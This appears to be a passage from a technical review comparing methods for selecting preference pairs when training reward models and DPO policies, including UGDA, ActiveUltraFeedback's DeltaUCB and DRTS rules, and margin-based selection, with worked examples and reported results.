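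Measuring disagreement on single responses may also waste some of GPT-4's work. Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 1, 5 and 9, and response B scores of 0, 4 and 8. Both responses have a high variance, but every model scores A exactly 1 point above B. The variance comes from constant offsets between the models, which ordinary pairwise training leaves undetermined, as the cross-prompt problem showed. The standard deviation of the margin would ignore these offsets.

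For the accuracy tests, Sun and colleagues built the reward models on a two-billion-parameter model. The main comparison was with retraining on a random quarter of the responses, also scored by GPT-4.

| Selection | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| UGDA | 69.3% | 68.5% |

UGDA was 2.9 points better on helpfulness and 2.4 points better on harmlessness with the same amount of new data. However, the reference responses used to measure influence came from the test sets of the same dataset. The selection therefore favoured training data that resembled the preferred test responses, which may have inflated these gains.

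An ablation compared the full method with random selection, selection by variance only and selection by influence only. A larger, 13-billion-parameter reward model scored the resulting policies. Sun and colleagues report that removing either step made the results worse, so disagreement seems useful but not sufficient.

They also compared GPT-4's scores with those of human raters. Depending on the score, the two matched on 84% to 90% of responses, while random guessing would match about a fifth of the time. This supports using GPT-4 in place of people here. But GPT-4 also judged some of the final answers, so if it favors something people don't, such as longer answers, both the training scores and those judgments would reward it.

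UGDA held up fairly well when Sun and colleagues reversed 20% of the original preference labels. The larger reward model's average helpfulness score for the policy fell from 0.83 to 0.75 with UGDA, and from 0.69 to 0.57 with retraining on random responses. New labels from outside can correct what the reward model learned from wrong ones. SURF has no such correction, which may partly explain why it does badly with an unreliable teacher.

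The reward model improved on every part of RewardBench except reasoning. Sun and colleagues suspect that the selected responses included few reasoning tasks. Selecting data for uncertainty and influence can therefore narrow the range of subjects covered.

### How ActiveUltraFeedback chooses pairs

MARS starts from finished pairs and UGDA from single responses, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* chooses which two responses to compare. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. An ensemble predicts a score for every answer, a selection rule picks two answers, and a separate language model judges which is better. The ensemble retrains on the growing set of labelled pairs before the next batch of prompts.

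The DeltaUCB rule picks the two answers with the largest plausible gap in score. It gives each answer an upper and a lower limit, which are the ensemble's mean score plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The gap is the upper limit of one answer minus the lower limit of the other. The following invented scores show how this works when the multiple is 1.

| Answer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
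|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 2.4 |

A and C have the largest difference in mean scores, at 2.5. DeltaUCB instead picks A and D, because 3.2 − (−0.8) = 4.0. D has a higher mean than C, but the ensemble's estimate for D is less certain, so D could turn out to be much worse. A rule called InfoMax uses only uncertainty and picks B and D, where the most optimistic and most pessimistic predictions for the comparison are furthest apart.

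Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) uses random draws instead of limits. It draws a plausible score for every answer and selects the answer with the highest, then draws new scores and selects the answer with the lowest. In the example, A would usually score highest in the first draw, while B, C or D might score lowest in the second. The two selected answers still tend to have a large gap between their scores, but the pair isn't always the same.

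The main experiment used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 prompts, then trained a new reward model and, separately, a new policy with DPO on each dataset. The table shows the gains over the starting model on scales from 0 to 1. Policy scores are averages over four benchmarks, and reward-model scores come from RewardBench 2.

| Selection rule | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|
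| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two promising answers (Double Thompson Sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a 0.6B and a 32B model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Based on repeated runs, differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models are probably noise. By that standard, InfoMax was no better than random selection for reward models and clearly worse for policies. DeltaUCB and DRTS beat random selection for both reward models and policies. They also did about as well as or better than judging all 30 answers, although they had only two answers judged per prompt.

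Large gaps helped policies more than reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full original UltraFeedback dataset. About two thirds of DeltaUCB's lead over random selection on the policy benchmarks came from AlpacaEval, so the benefit was mostly in open-ended answers. DeltaUCB also did better on average on the other three benchmarks.

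The last row of the table shows that large gaps aren't enough to train a reward model. Always pairing a small model with a large one from the same family produced the best policies under DPO but by far the worst reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes this to a lack of diversity and to the models' limited training data. The reward model may have learned to recognise the small model's style instead of judging quality. These pairs were also much less effective when the policy was trained with IPO or SimPO, two alternatives to DPO.

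### Do the findings conflict?

InfoMax performed poorly, which seems to contradict the results from MARS and UGDA, and from B-Pref, where asking about uncertain pairs trained a simulated robot better than asking about random ones. The difference may arise because the methods select from different pools. MARS selects which human labels to reuse, UGDA selects which of a policy's own responses need new scores, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* selects two answers from models of very different quality.

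In that setting, selecting by uncertainty alone can easily produce a pair of odd answers, neither of which the policy should imitate. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the policy learns little from a pair of poor answers. A reward model can still learn from such a pair, which may explain why InfoMax did much worse with policies than with reward models.

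Like uncertainty sampling, DeltaUCB can favour answers the model is unsure about. In the example, it chose D over C because the ensemble's estimate for D was more uncertain. Its success is evidence for comparing answers that might be very different, including some the model can't yet score well, rather than for a confidence filter, which would favour pairs whose gap the model already predicts reliably.

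Part of the conflict is real, however. Double Thompson Sampling tends to pick two good answers with a small gap between them, and reward models trained on its pairs were worse than those trained on random pairs. But the ten-segment example suggested that comparisons among the best behaviours matter most once a policy is good. Both findings can be right, since a reward model trained almost entirely on good answers gets few examples of bad ones, and the judge's labels are probably less reliable when two answers are close. The experiment didn't test a deliberate mixture of close and distant pairs.

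### Small gaps according to whom?

Other researchers have found benefits from small gaps in datasets that already have labels. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) propose one such rule in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for each response:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy).

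Qi and colleagues calculate each response's implicit reward, which is high if training made the response more likely. They subtract the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's and keep the pairs with the smallest differences. The model used to calculate these differences is usually not the one later trained on the selected data.

They tested the rule on four datasets, for both reward models and DPO. It beat five other selection methods when each kept the same amount of data. With 10% of the pairs, it also beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. Keeping between 10% and 15% of the pairs worked best.

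These results are often less about near ties than they appear. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so a gap of −5 counts as smaller than zero. If the selecting model disagrees with a quarter of the labels, it ranks every pair in the lowest tenth opposite to its label. The paper justifies the method by showing that the gradient is largest at a gap of zero, but this holds only if negative gaps are excluded. The gradient can be almost twice as large for strongly negative gaps as it is at zero.

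MARS neglects pairs that its reward model confidently misranks, while Qi and colleagues' rule selects such pairs first. The rule's success suggests that many of these pairs were labeled correctly and helped correct the reward model's mistakes. It could do much worse on a dataset with many wrong labels, because it would also select mislabeled pairs early.

The apparent disagreement about large and small gaps is easier to understand once we know which model measures the gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that explicit margins, from a reward model, and implicit margins, from the policy, often contradict each other on the same data. They propose selecting pairs by the distance from the policy's current margin to the explicit target margin. The table shows a simplified version for four invented pairs, subtracting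 one margin from the other.

| Margin according to the label source | Learner's current margin | Difference | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 5 | A probably correct label fixes a mistake |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Very little, since the learner already agrees |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Very little, and the label is doubtful |
| 0.2 | 4 | −3.8 | The learner exaggerates a small difference |

A rule that selects pairs with large gaps according to the label source picks the first two. MARS, applied to the learner's margins, would make the most copies of the third pair, and a signed rule would start with the first. Both margins are needed to tell that the first pair is useful and the second is redundant. Huang and colleagues report that their measure selected better training data than existing measures across several models and training objectives, including when the models generated the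 data themselves.

The fourth pair is harder to use because a subtraction ranks it last, and if a label names a winner and agrees with the learner, it would only reinforce the learner's exaggeration. An "equal" label would correct the learner, as it did for the robot in B-Pref.

The combination works only if the two margins contain different information. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between them, and some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. By contrast, implicit margins from models with one and three billion parameters agreed closely, so a small model can probably estimate which pairs are difficult for a larger one.

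The same study also found that a pair with the largest margin under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another of similar quality. A large margin from a single model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a second reward model with different training could help check it.

A large gap is also more useful when the responses have few irrelevant differences. *DCRM* (2025) scores response pairs by their reward margin relative to how much the responses differ overall, and finds that datasets with higher scores generally train better policies. If a correct answer is also longer, friendlier and full of headings, the policy may learn any of these features. If the two answers differ only in one wrong step, the policy is less likely to learn an irrelevant feature. The revised version of MARS seems to conflict with this because it uses semantic distance to increase contrast. But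 distance alone can't show that a near-identical pair with a real error in one response has both a clear contrast in quality and few irrelevant differences.

Methods that select the pairs with the largest margins can still preserve some variety. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains models that work with images, keeps up to four such pairs for each instruction but lets each response appear in at most two of them. Without that limit, one exceptionally bad response could be the rejected response in all four pairs, and the policy would learn mainly to avoid it.
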